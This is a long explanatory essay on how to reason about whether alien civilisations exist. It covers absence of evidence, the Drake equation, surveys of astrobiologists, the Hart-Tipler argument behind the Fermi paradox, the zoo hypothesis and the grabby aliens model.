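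Other philosophers go further and say that people should deny a thing exists until they have good reason to think it does. Norwood Hanson argued for this in 1967, and the journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote more sharply that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." One point in favour of this view is that nearly everyone treats goblins and the Loch Ness monster this way.

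Antony replies that Hanson chose convenient examples. Nobody has strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, yet many researchers think they may be, and it would be odd to call those researchers irrational. Hanson's rule can also lead to contradictions, because it requires people to deny that earthworms are conscious. But nobody has strong evidence that the boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures lies above earthworms, so the rule requires people to deny that as well. Denying it amounts to saying that earthworms *are* conscious.

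The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers life in distant galaxies as another counterexample, since it could easily exist without giving us any reason to believe in it. The entry suggests a narrower rule that applies only when we would expect evidence if the thing existed, which is in effect Walton's premise about rain on the tin roof. That rule no longer covers the final dragon. Eva and Hartmann add that standard probability theory has no established way to adjust a credence merely because good arguments are missing, so a lack of arguments may not justify an update as a failed search does.

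Hanson's side often appeals to the burden of proof, the duty to support a claim in a debate. Antony traces this duty to Roman law and argues that it is a rule of procedure. Someone who denies that electrons exist may well have the burden of proof in an argument with physicists, but the physicists still need evidence to believe in electrons. Similarly, Sagan should argue for his dragon because he brought it up, but that duty does not change how probable the dragon is.

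That leaves agnosticism, or suspending judgement. Graham Oppy's *Weak Agnosticism Defended* describes a strong agnostic as someone who thinks that, without good evidence either way, reason requires people neither to affirm nor to deny that God exists. This position is attractive where nobody can defend a prior probability, but much less so for the dragon, which is improbable before anyone looks. In *What is an Agnostic?*, Russell allowed that an agnostic might think God too improbable to be worth considering in practice. In 1958 he described himself as an agnostic who was for all practical purposes an atheist, and used the teapot again to explain why.

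Stating credences removes much of this disagreement, because calling someone an agnostic or a denier adds little once their credence is known. A person who puts the dragon's existence at 1 in 2 million, for example, has not proved that it isn't there but will take no precautions against it.

### Whether the teapot is a fair comparison

Sharlow's main objection is that people already had good reason to think there was no teapot. China teapots come from Earth, and in 1952 nobody could launch one into orbit around the Sun. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a similar point in 2014, adding that no country able to launch a teapot would be frivolous enough to do it, and that if one had, the launch would have been widely reported. He may have underestimated how frivolous a launch could be, since the company SpaceX sent a sports car into orbit around the Sun in 2018, but that launch was widely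 reported.

Sharlow suggests replacing the teapot with an oblong rock that has two craters, or with an unknown sparrow-sized bird deep in the Amazon. There is no direct evidence for these either, but hardly anyone would confidently deny that they exist. Russell himself did not treat all unseen things alike. In the same essay he wrote that there may be life elsewhere, "but, if there is, we know nothing about it".

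In 2012, another philosopher, Peter van Inwagen, looked for a general principle that would extend the verdict on the teapot to God. He considered a rule against believing anything we have no reason to think true, and a narrower rule covering only those claims that are also highly improbable. If the broader rule requires us to deny such claims, it also requires us to deny that the unknown bird exists. Anyone who uses the narrower rule must first show that God is improbable, which makes the comparison with the teapot unnecessary.

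This is a good objection to using the teapot as an argument that God does not exist, but Russell wanted to show only that "you can't disprove it" is no reason to believe something, and an absurd object is enough for that. Atheists who want the stronger conclusion need a separate argument for a low prior, and the Stanford Encyclopedia sets one out. It starts with two broad views, that the physical world produced minds and that something mental produced the physical world, and treats them as about equally probable before any evidence. A single creator who is all-knowing, all-powerful and morally perfect is a far more specific claim than "something mental", and therefore much less probable. If the evidence then favours neither side, this God remains very improbable, and suspending judgement would be a mistake. Theists can dispute both the prior and the evidence, but the dispute is then at least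 about probability rather than the burden of proof.

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, raises the different objection that two people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, while an atheist and a theist also disagree about why there is a world at all. An undetected civilisation is like the teapot in this respect, because believers and sceptics can accept the same physics and star charts. Its prior is probably closer to that of Sharlow's rock than to the teapot's, since we know of one civilisation and thousands of planets. The simulation hypothesis is more like theism, since it concerns where everything we observe comes from.

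### Three kinds of untestable claim

Russell's teapot, unlike Sagan's final dragon, is untestable only because we lack the equipment. A better telescope or a thorough enough search by spacecraft could find it. In 1936 Ayer gave mountains on the far side of the Moon as an example of something nobody could yet check, and a Soviet probe photographed that side in 1959. People are also bad at predicting which tests will stay impossible. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. For claims that we lack only the equipment to test, *a* is 0 only for now.

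Some claims are not testable by us, however good our instruments become, because no trace can reach us. Antony mentions the claim that Aristotle sneezed on his twentieth birthday. Anyone in the room would have known, but the evidence is gone. We also cannot test for a civilisation so far away that its light will never reach us, though its existence is an ordinary matter of fact that its own inhabitants can confirm. Our failure to detect it is not evidence against it, so to judge whether it exists we have to rely on what we know about how often civilisations arise.

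The final version of Sagan's dragon and the five-minute-old world are compatible with any observation, so no instrument or vantage point could help test them. A claim can be untestable from the start, or its supporters can make it untestable by amending it after each failed test, as Sagan does with the dragon. Someone who answers every empty search for aliens by saying that they can evade any search does the same to a claim that was originally testable.

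## Estimating the number of civilisations before finding any

In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting about listening for alien signals. He wrote down what one would have to know in order to say how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect, and multiplied the items together:

*N* = *R* × *fp* × *ne* × *fl* × *fi* × *fc* × *L*

The result, *N*, is an average, so it can be a fraction. If *N* is 0.001, a thousand galaxies like ours would have about one detectable civilisation between them at any given time.

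Astronomers have measured the first two factors fairly well. About two solar masses of new stars form in our galaxy each year, according to *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026), and most stars have planets. Habitable planets are harder to count, partly because people disagree about what makes a planet habitable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports values of *ne* ranging from below one in a trillion, in arguments that the Earth is a very rare kind of planet, to above one, in arguments that count icy moons. The other four factors are guesses. We know of one planet with life and one species that builds radio transmitters, and that species has had them for little more than a century.

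| Factor | Meaning | Basis | Range in Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Stars formed per year | Measured | 1 to 100 |
| *fp* | Share of stars with planets | Measured | 0.1 to 1 |
| *ne* | Habitable planets per star with planets | Partly measured | 0.1 to 1 |
| *fl* | Share of those planets on which life begins | Guess | Almost 0 to 1 |
| *fi* | Share of those on which intelligence evolves | Guess | 0.001 to 1 |
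| *fc* | Share of those that become detectable | Guess | 0.01 to 1 |
| *L* | Years for which they stay detectable | Guess | 100 to 10 billion |

Suppose that two stars form each year, all stars have planets, and there is one habitable planet for every two stars. Life and intelligence arise on every habitable planet, and a tenth of the intelligent species transmit for 10,000 years each. Then *N* is 1,000. If life begins on only one habitable planet in a million and nothing else changes, *N* is 0.001. Biologists don't know enough about the origin of life to rule out either figure.

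The Drake equation estimates *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, and published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The equation is still best used as what the astronomer Jill Tarter called "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance".

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Nearly two-thirds of the published estimates put *N* above 100. Anyone who accepts one of those estimates has to explain why we have detected nobody, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes largely from multiplying single best guesses.

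"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. If we use the best single guess for each, 0.1, their product is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of there being none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

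But nobody in the example knows that the factors are all 0.1. When a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. In half of the draws, the expected number of civilisations is below about nine. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies raise it; with all nine factors at their maximum, there would be about 51,000 civilisations. The same thing happens in a simpler case: if a coin toss decides whether a galaxy has 200 civilisations or none, the average is 100 and the chance of none is 50%.

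Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the real equation, counting us as alone in the galaxy if *N* was below 1 and alone in the observable universe if it was below 10⁻¹⁰. They first drew each factor at random from the estimates other people had published. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With their own ranges, shown in the table, the chances rose to 52% and 38%. The average *N* in this second model was 27 million, even though the model makes it more likely than not that we are alone in the galaxy.

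Most of the uncertainty comes from *fl*, the share of habitable planets on which life begins. The model treats the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at some rate per year and per volume of suitable material. The time available is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000 and the volume by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The rate is even more uncertain, because the odds against molecules coming together by chance grow exponentially with their size. Sandberg and colleagues therefore represent their uncertainty as a bell curve centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

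That curve determines the result for the observable universe. Even with every other factor at the bottom of its range, *N* cannot fall below 10⁻¹⁰ unless life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000. A biologist who was sure that *fl* is at least 1% would get 0% from the same model instead of 38%, but she would need a reason for being sure. The early start of life on Earth, which people often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, then intelligent beings will mostly find that life on their planet started early, however rarely it starts at all.

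The 52% and 38% are priors, since they were calculated without using the results of any search. Adding a survey of 1,000 stars that found nothing raises the 52% to only 53%. Including other evidence can raise it as high as 99.6%, and the absence of visitors makes the largest difference. Updating on the evidence cuts the median of *fl* to a seventh or less, but reduces the median of *L* by only about half at most. On this model, finding no civilisations is therefore mainly evidence that life seldom begins, and only weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves.

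### Whether our own existence counts

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, arrive at a similarly divided prior without listing any chemistry. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone is about to drop an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. It is reasonable to expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. For it to dissolve in half, conditions would have to be so close to the threshold for dissolving that small differences between the beakers decided the outcome. If the beakers represent Earth-like planets and dissolving represents the start of life, we should expect life to start on nearly all such planets or on almost none.

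Kipping and Lewis consider a crowded universe incompatible with what astronomers see. A successful search would then require the narrow range between a crowded universe and a nearly empty one, where civilisations arise and die out at comparable rates. How improbable that range is depends on how much credence one gives to extremely small rates. That credence also produced the 38%.

Jaynes thought that testing a single beaker would be very informative, but Kipping and Lewis argue that this does not carry over to life on Earth, because he had in mind an experimenter who would still be there if the chemical failed to dissolve. The physicist Brandon Carter made this point about life in 1983. Balbi and Lingam (2023) restate it in *Beyond Mediocrity*, arguing that as long as the chance of life beginning is not zero, we should find ourselves on a planet where it began. For the same reason, the Earth's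 seas are poor evidence that most planets have them, since we could hardly have evolved on a planet without any.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that Carter's reasoning is mistaken because life on Earth is old evidence, which we should weigh by asking how probable it was before we observed it. The chance of a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and it does not become 1 because we have seen it happen.

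Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, show how much depends on this. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of there being even one would be below 5%. Since there is one, they discard all the versions of the model below that limit. Their rerun of the model had put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 26%, and the cut reduces it to 2.4%. For our galaxy alone, the chance falls only from 48% to 32%. (The original 38% probably became 26% because they measured the spread of *fl* in powers of 2.718 instead of powers of ten, which gives about that figure.)

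Whitmire's coin analogy leaves out the difficulty, because somebody would have been there to see the coin land tails. A prisoner who survives a firing squad is a better analogy for his side. The prisoner may reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. But if the universe extends far beyond the part we can see, civilisations would arise somewhere even if they were extremely rare, and each would find at least one civilisation, itself, in its own observable universe. We could then infer little from our existence about how common civilisations are. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed, so their 2.4% depends on an unsettled question in philosophy.

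### What astrobiologists think

Most scientists who work on the subject nevertheless expect that life exists elsewhere. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed 1,176 astrobiologists in February 2024, and 521 replied within two weeks. The researchers defined astrobiology broadly enough to include chemists who study how life began on Earth. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that at least basic life is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Separate surveys, with somewhat lower response rates, asked astrobiologists about complex life, meaning organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and about life at least as intelligent as humans.

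Among astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed or strongly agreed about basic life, 67.4% about complex life and 58.2% about intelligent life. In a fourth survey, 88.4% of 534 scientists from other fields agreed about basic life, so the result does not seem to arise because people who already believe in extraterrestrial life become astrobiologists. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

These figures are shares of people and don't convert directly into probabilities. Someone who is 60% confident and someone who is 99.9% confident can both agree that alien life is likely, so the 58.2% doesn't mean that intelligent aliens have a 58.2% chance of existing.

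The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. Sixty of the 521 astrobiologists chose "neutral" on basic life. In *Do aliens exist?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers suggests also reporting the result without them, which raises agreement to 451 out of 461, or 97.8%. He argues that neutral is the safe choice because it can't be wrong. But on a question without direct evidence, people may also choose it after careful thought. For intelligent life, 58% agreed and 10.2% disagreed, which leaves nearly 32% neutral. Excluding the neutral answers would raise agreement to 85%.

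Counting neutral answers as a credence of 50% causes a different problem, because it can raise the average credence even when few respondents agree. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, after two announcements in 2025, one about gases on the distant planet K2-18b and one about a rock on Mars. Only 6.6% of astrobiologists agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 15.1% agreed about the rock. The average credences were still 28.4% and 40.8%, and about half of each figure came from the neutral votes. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues point out that some of those voters may have been declining to speculate.

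### A very large number times an unknown one

Vickers thinks the 86.6% might be surprisingly low. If there are 100 billion billion habitable worlds (10²⁰) and life has a one in a billion billion chance (10⁻¹⁸) of starting on each, we should still expect about 100 worlds with life. He says only the most radical pessimists should have disagreed with the statement. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, make the same kind of argument about intelligence. They cite an estimate of 10²² habitable planets and conclude that the "extraordinary claim" is that only the Earth has a technological civilisation.

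A large number of planets guarantees nothing unless we also know that the chance of life on each is not much smaller than one divided by that number. If Vickers's chance were 10⁻²² instead of 10⁻¹⁸, the probability of life on any of his 10²⁰ worlds would be about 1%. We can't dismiss 10⁻²² as too small, because people have no useful intuitions about the odds of a chemical process they don't understand. Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan calculated in 2016, as Baak and Snoek report, that humanity is probably the only technological species that has ever arisen in the observable universe if the chance of one arising per habitable planet is below about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. The bell curve that Sandberg and colleagues used for the origin of life puts nearly a third of its probability below that threshold, even before accounting for the chance that intelligence evolves. Their curve may be too wide, but showing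 that would require knowledge of how life begins, which counting more planets doesn't provide.

The philosopher Roy Mash (1993), in *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, observed that appeals to big numbers often rely covertly on generalising from one case, the Earth. He thought the dispute came down to conflicting intuitions that nobody could yet resolve. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, but Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, argues that Mash's objection still holds in essence. This seems right, because these discoveries improve our knowledge of *fp* and *ne* but not of *fl* or *fi*.

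A vast universe also need not be densely inhabited, as Cowie points out in *The fatal flaw in our search for alien life*. Vickers's 100 inhabited worlds would be spread over more than 100 billion galaxies, so fewer than one galaxy in a billion would have any. His survey statement would be true, but a search of our own galaxy would almost certainly find nothing.

### Whether expert agreement is evidence

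Agreement among experts is usually a good reason to believe something. When geologists agree about the age of a rock, they have measured it, and would probably have agreed on a different age if the rock had been older. The likelihood ratio can show whether this holds for aliens. It measures how much more probable it is that 58.2% of astrobiologists would agree if intelligent aliens exist than if they don't.

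Astrobiologists' opinions are probably very weak evidence about whether undetected civilisations exist. If the nearest civilisation is in a distant galaxy, astrobiologists on Earth have the same telescopes, fossils and laboratory results as they would if it had never arisen, so they would give the same answers. Their opinions could still be some evidence about basic life, since chemists who study its origin may have a sense of how difficult the steps are, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. The 521 opinions are also not 521 separate pieces of evidence if most of them rest on the same argument about the number of planets.

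Vickers and colleagues partly accept this. They use a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that rates claims by expert agreement and strength of evidence, and they conclude that the survey justifies at least moderate, but not high, confidence in basic life. When a reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero, Vickers and colleagues asked four people at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh to rate it. After about 20 minutes, the panel settled on 7 out of 10, counting indirect evidence. Habitable environments are indirect evidence, so the reviewer's zero was too low. But the panel's rating is another sample of expert opinion, so it can't show that the experts surveyed had good grounds for their opinions.

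Eldadi and colleagues cite the 58.2% in arguing for public money to search for alien technology. A search can be worth paying for even if most experts expect it to fail, provided it is cheap enough and a discovery would matter enough. Funders need to know how likely aliens are to be within reach of the instruments, and the survey had no question about that.

### A public more certain than the experts

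In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) then compared the experts' answers with those of an interested public. They collected 6,114 responses in one week of November 2025. Of the respondents, 95.0% thought intelligent life exists beyond the Earth, and 62.6% chose the strongest answer, "definitely exists".

The sample was far from typical. The researchers recruited people through social media, and people who seldom think about aliens probably ignored the link. Of the respondents, 78% were men, 78% had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two-thirds described themselves as very or extremely engaged with science. Broader polls that the paper cites found much less belief. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 65% of Americans said their best guess was that intelligent life exists on other planets, and an earlier survey of 24 countries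 found 47%. Of the nine traits the researchers tested, how often respondents came across material about UFOs best predicted their belief, though believers may look for more of it.

Respondents then read that 58.2% of astrobiology experts think intelligent alien life likely exists. The text put the number of experts at over 500, but 521 was the number who had answered the survey about basic life. Among the 5,106 people who correctly repeated the percentage afterwards, average belief on the five-point scale fell from 4.53 to 4.46. The share answering "definitely exists" fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and nearly all of those who changed from that answer moved to "probably exists". The paper describes no control group that answered twice without reading the figure, so even this small change may have come from being asked again.

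Eldadi and colleagues interpret the result as resistance to expert information. That may be partly right, but a respondent who knew that the experts have no data on *fl* or *fi* would have had a good reason not to move towards 58.2%. Most respondents still answered "definitely exists", and the same lack of data is a reason against that answer too.

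## The absence of aliens on Earth

Nobody needs a telescope to observe that no aliens live on Earth. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, called this observation "Fact A". He thought scientists had overlooked it because it did not come from a measuring instrument. Hart, an American astrophysicist, built a short argument on it:

1. There are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now.
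2. If there were intelligent beings elsewhere in our galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled it, as people have settled the Earth.
3. Settling the galaxy takes much less time than the galaxy has existed, so they would be here by now.
4. Therefore they do not exist.

The first premise allows for visitors who came and left. Most of the paper defends the other two premises by rejecting different explanations of why no aliens are here now.

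Some people think aliens have not reached Earth because the stars are too far apart. A trip to Sirius takes 88 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Hart suggested that travellers could be frozen, live for thousands of years, or leave the arrival to their descendants. He calculated that a ship powered by nuclear fusion would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and stop. His calculation shows that physics permits the journey, but not that anyone can build a ship that works for 88 years.

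Hart rejected another explanation, that aliens have not had time to reach us. He imagined a civilisation that settles the 100 nearest stars and whose colonies then do the same. If the frontier advanced at a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses between voyages. A civilisation with a head start of 2 million years should therefore have arrived. The galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for the first two spacefaring species to appear within 2 million years of each other.

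The coincidence would be less remarkable if something had stopped all civilisations from spreading until recently. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) discuss one candidate, the gamma-ray bursts that some dying stars produce, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. These bursts may once have sterilised large parts of the galaxy so often that no civilisation could spread, and then become rarer as fewer massive stars formed.

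The most popular explanations concern how aliens behave. For example, they might prefer contemplation to travel, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently, as might the inhabitants of every other planet. The explanation therefore has to cover every species at every time. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy". Hart's reply is strong against anyone who believes in thousands of civilisations. It is much weaker if there have been only two or three, although believing in so few means accepting most of his conclusion.

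Hart also considered past visits. If aliens came within the last 5,000 years, their timing was an even greater coincidence. If they came 50 million years ago, we still need to explain why nobody has come since and stayed. He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in our galaxy and that a large search for radio messages was "probably a waste of time and money".

### Fermi's question and Tipler's machines

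People usually call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to both words. Fermi never published anything on the subject. At a lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, he and three other physicists were discussing flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for New York's missing public trash cans, and Fermi asked, "where is everybody?" Herbert York, one of the other physicists, remembered Fermi then suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. Hart later rejected these explanations. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" seems to have first appeared in print in 1977, two years after Hart's paper.

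In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with machines. He imagined a probe with roughly human intelligence that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and sends them on. He thought such machines could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years using the rockets of his day. A single civilisation would need to launch only one working probe. Ornstein (1982) noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that machines avoid the expense of keeping a crew alive.

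Tipler concluded that we are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. This goes much further than his evidence, because probes from other galaxies would have to cross far greater distances. According to Gray, Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he stopped NASA's funding for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Gray also objects that the argument from the absence of aliens is not a paradox. It assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth, and that they would stay for millions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false. He adds that two hundred years ago people could have said of dinosaurs that "they are not here", and the evidence was found later. Ćirković (2016) replies in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* that whether something is a problem does not depend on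 who named it, and that progress in astrobiology has made this problem worse.

Gray is right about the history and right that nobody has derived a contradiction. But he treats the argument as worthless unless all its assumptions are certain. Uncertain assumptions only weaken it, by an amount that depends on how probable they are.

### Ten older civilisations

Suppose that ten civilisations arose in our galaxy before ours, and each independently had a 50% chance of leaving traces here that we would have noticed by now. The chance that we would see no traces is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1%. If each had only a 1% chance of leaving such traces, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90%.

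The table shows how someone's beliefs change if they start out 50% confident that there were no older civilisations, 25% confident that there were ten that expanded, and 25% confident that there were ten that were quiet.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of seeing no traces | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No older civilisations | 50% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Ten expanding civilisations | 25% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
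| Ten quiet civilisations | 25% | 90.4% | 31.1% |

The absence of aliens on Earth nearly rules out expanding civilisations but barely changes the probability of quiet ones. This person's credence in older civilisations of either kind falls from 50% to 31%, a real drop but still far from Hart's conclusion.

The example also assumes that the civilisations are independent, which is much of what Hart's critics dispute. His argument against explanations based on what aliens want works because different species would want different things, but the laws of physics are the same for all of them. If there is a 20% chance that interstellar travel is impractical for everyone, the chance of seeing no traces is at least 20%, whether there were ten older civilisations or ten million. Someone who began at even odds between many expansion-minded civilisations and none would then still give the first possibility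 a probability of at least about 17%. This is why the feasibility of travel matters much more than the number of stars. It also helps to explain why Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's estimate that we are alone depended heavily on how they counted the absence of visitors.

### Whether anyone is here

The probability *a* that we would have detected aliens depends on what they left. It is close to 1 for settlers living openly on Earth, but far lower for a small probe on an asteroid or a camp abandoned long ago. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that artefacts of a civilisation on Earth more than about 4 million years ago would be unlikely to be found. All the pollution of our industrial age would form a layer of sediment only about a centimetre thick.

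Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling continuously at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy up to 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But they call the Hart-Tipler argument flawed, because hardly anyone has looked systematically for probes or signs of past visits. This is a good objection to Tipler, whose machines might be small and need not have stopped on Earth. It is less effective against Hart, because settlers who had taken over the planet and stayed would be obvious without a search.

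If aliens are visiting now, Fact A is false. Between May and November 2026, the US government released eight batches of files on unidentified objects, which people hoped would settle the question. The first contained military imagery, NASA pictures from the Apollo era, and files from agencies including the FBI and the State Department, according to The Debrief. The eighth included a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*). The Pentagon office that investigates such reports describes the archived cases as unresolved, meaning that the government cannot say definitively what people saw (AARO, *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative*). The office has found no verifiable evidence of aliens (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026, *Limits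 on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*) examined 112 of the videos and found that none gave the distance to the object, which is needed to work out its speed. In one, the object could be a bird close to the camera or a large craft a kilometre away flying at five times the speed of sound. Another video was easier to explain. Its six objects flickered between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, as birds do when they flap their wings, and the aircraft's own motion would have made slow birds seem fast (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2026, *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*). Videos that would look the same whether they showed birds or spacecraft have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the releases give almost no reason to doubt Fact A.

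### Slow settlers

In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that interstellar settlers would spread much more slowly than Hart thought. They treated settlement as a kind of diffusion, in which a colony sends out ships when its population grows. According to Wright and colleagues' summary of the results, civilisations whose populations kept growing strongly would fill the galaxy in about 100 million years, but those with no population growth could take about 10 billion years, roughly the age of the galaxy. Later models allowed some colonies to stop expanding. These can block colonies that would have kept expanding, leaving empty regions thousands of light years across, and the Earth could be in one of them.

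Wright and colleagues object that the stars in these models do not move. Stars drift past one another, so a colony that stays put gets new neighbouring stars about every 100,000 years. They imagined ships no faster than our space probes, with a range of about 33 light years, and colonies that each launch one every 10,000 years. Even these settlers would fill the galaxy in a billion years at most, because the moving stars would carry them around it. Wright and colleagues also doubt that crowding would be the motive. A few ships could not relieve an overpopulated planet, and small groups of Europeans crossed oceans for many other reasons.

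Hart's calculation of travel times convincingly answers the claim that settlement would be too slow, provided that a typical colony launches successful ships before it dies out. It is less clear that settlers would still be here. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled a galaxy in which settlements last for a limited time and only some planets are worth settling. Civilisations could fill such a galaxy quickly, but it might then reach a balance in which some suitable systems are always empty. Earth could therefore have gone unvisited for millions of years even if the galaxy had plenty of inhabitants. Hart's argument requires every suitable planet to be occupied more or less permanently, which his calculation does not establish.

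In 1983, Sagan and Newman argued in reply to Tipler that a sensible civilisation would never build machines that copy themselves without limit, because the machines might consume the galaxy. They added that such a civilisation would try to stop anyone else from building them. The first claim relies on every civilisation being sensible. The second is better, since one powerful civilisation might be enough to police the rest, but it would need to reach the machines before they had spread too far.

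### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed that aliens know about us and deliberately leave us alone, much as people leave the animals in a nature reserve alone. He called this the zoo hypothesis, and predicted that we would never find the aliens because they don't want to be found and can prevent it.

Unlike the predictions of most other replies to Hart, Ball's is also what we would expect if there were no aliens.

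| Reply to Hart | What we should expect to find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Nobody can travel between stars | Perhaps signals from single planets, but no civilisation spread over many stars |
| Colonies die out or leave gaps | Settled regions elsewhere, and perhaps old traces in our solar system |
| Gamma-ray bursts delayed everyone | No civilisation much older than ours |
| Small probes are here unnoticed | Probes, once somebody searches the Moon and the asteroids well enough |
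| Aliens hide from us perfectly | Nothing |

Evidence could count against the first four replies. For example, if astronomers found a civilisation that had spread across a whole galaxy, we would know that interstellar travel is practical. A thorough search of the solar system that found nothing would count against unnoticed probes, but only the kinds it could have detected.

In Ball's version of the zoo hypothesis, aliens deliberately hide from us, like the friend who covers up bear tracks in Stephens's example. Finding aliens who had not meant us to find them would refute this version, but a failed search cannot count against it, so our credence in it has to rest on its prior probability.

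Hart rejected the hypothesis partly because nobody had proposed a way to test it, but the lack of a test does not make it false. His objection that every civilisation would have to cooperate is more serious. Wright and colleagues strengthen it by pointing out that messages between distant stars take longer than a lifetime, so a civilisation spread over many stars would break up into separate cultures. A believer can answer that not everyone has to agree, because whoever controls the space around the Sun could keep the others out. But they would have to do so for as long as anyone might visit, without a lapse that we noticed. The hypothesis could be true, but it requires a very particular kind of alien, and each added requirement makes it less probable, as with the properties of Sagan's dragon.

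### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues tried to use the fact that we have not met any expanding civilisations, which Hanson calls "grabby" aliens, to estimate how common they are. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they take the date humanity appeared as their starting evidence.

Suppose that intelligent life arises only after a series of very improbable steps, such as the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells. If there are six such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows with the sixth power of time, so a planet that has had twice as long is 64 times as likely to have done so. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, while the universe is less than 14 billion years old. Humanity then seems to have arrived suspiciously early. Hanson and colleagues calculated that over 99% of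 advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so species like ours can only arise before that happens. In their model, these "grabby" civilisations appear at random times and places, more often as the universe ages. They all expand at the same constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent other civilisations from arising there. The model has three adjustable numbers. Hanson and colleagues took one, the number of steps, from the history of life on Earth. They set another, how often grabby civilisations appear, by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations arise.

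The third number, the speed of expansion, is inferred from the fact that we see no other civilisations. Slow expanders would be visible as huge altered regions in the sky. Those moving at a large fraction of the speed of light arrive soon after their first light, so few civilisations have time to see them coming. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Fact A is still unsurprising in this model, because a species like ours can arise only where the settlers have not yet arrived.

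If grabby civilisations develop out of quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if no more than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes grabby. Hanson and colleagues thought this was bad news for people searching for alien signals.

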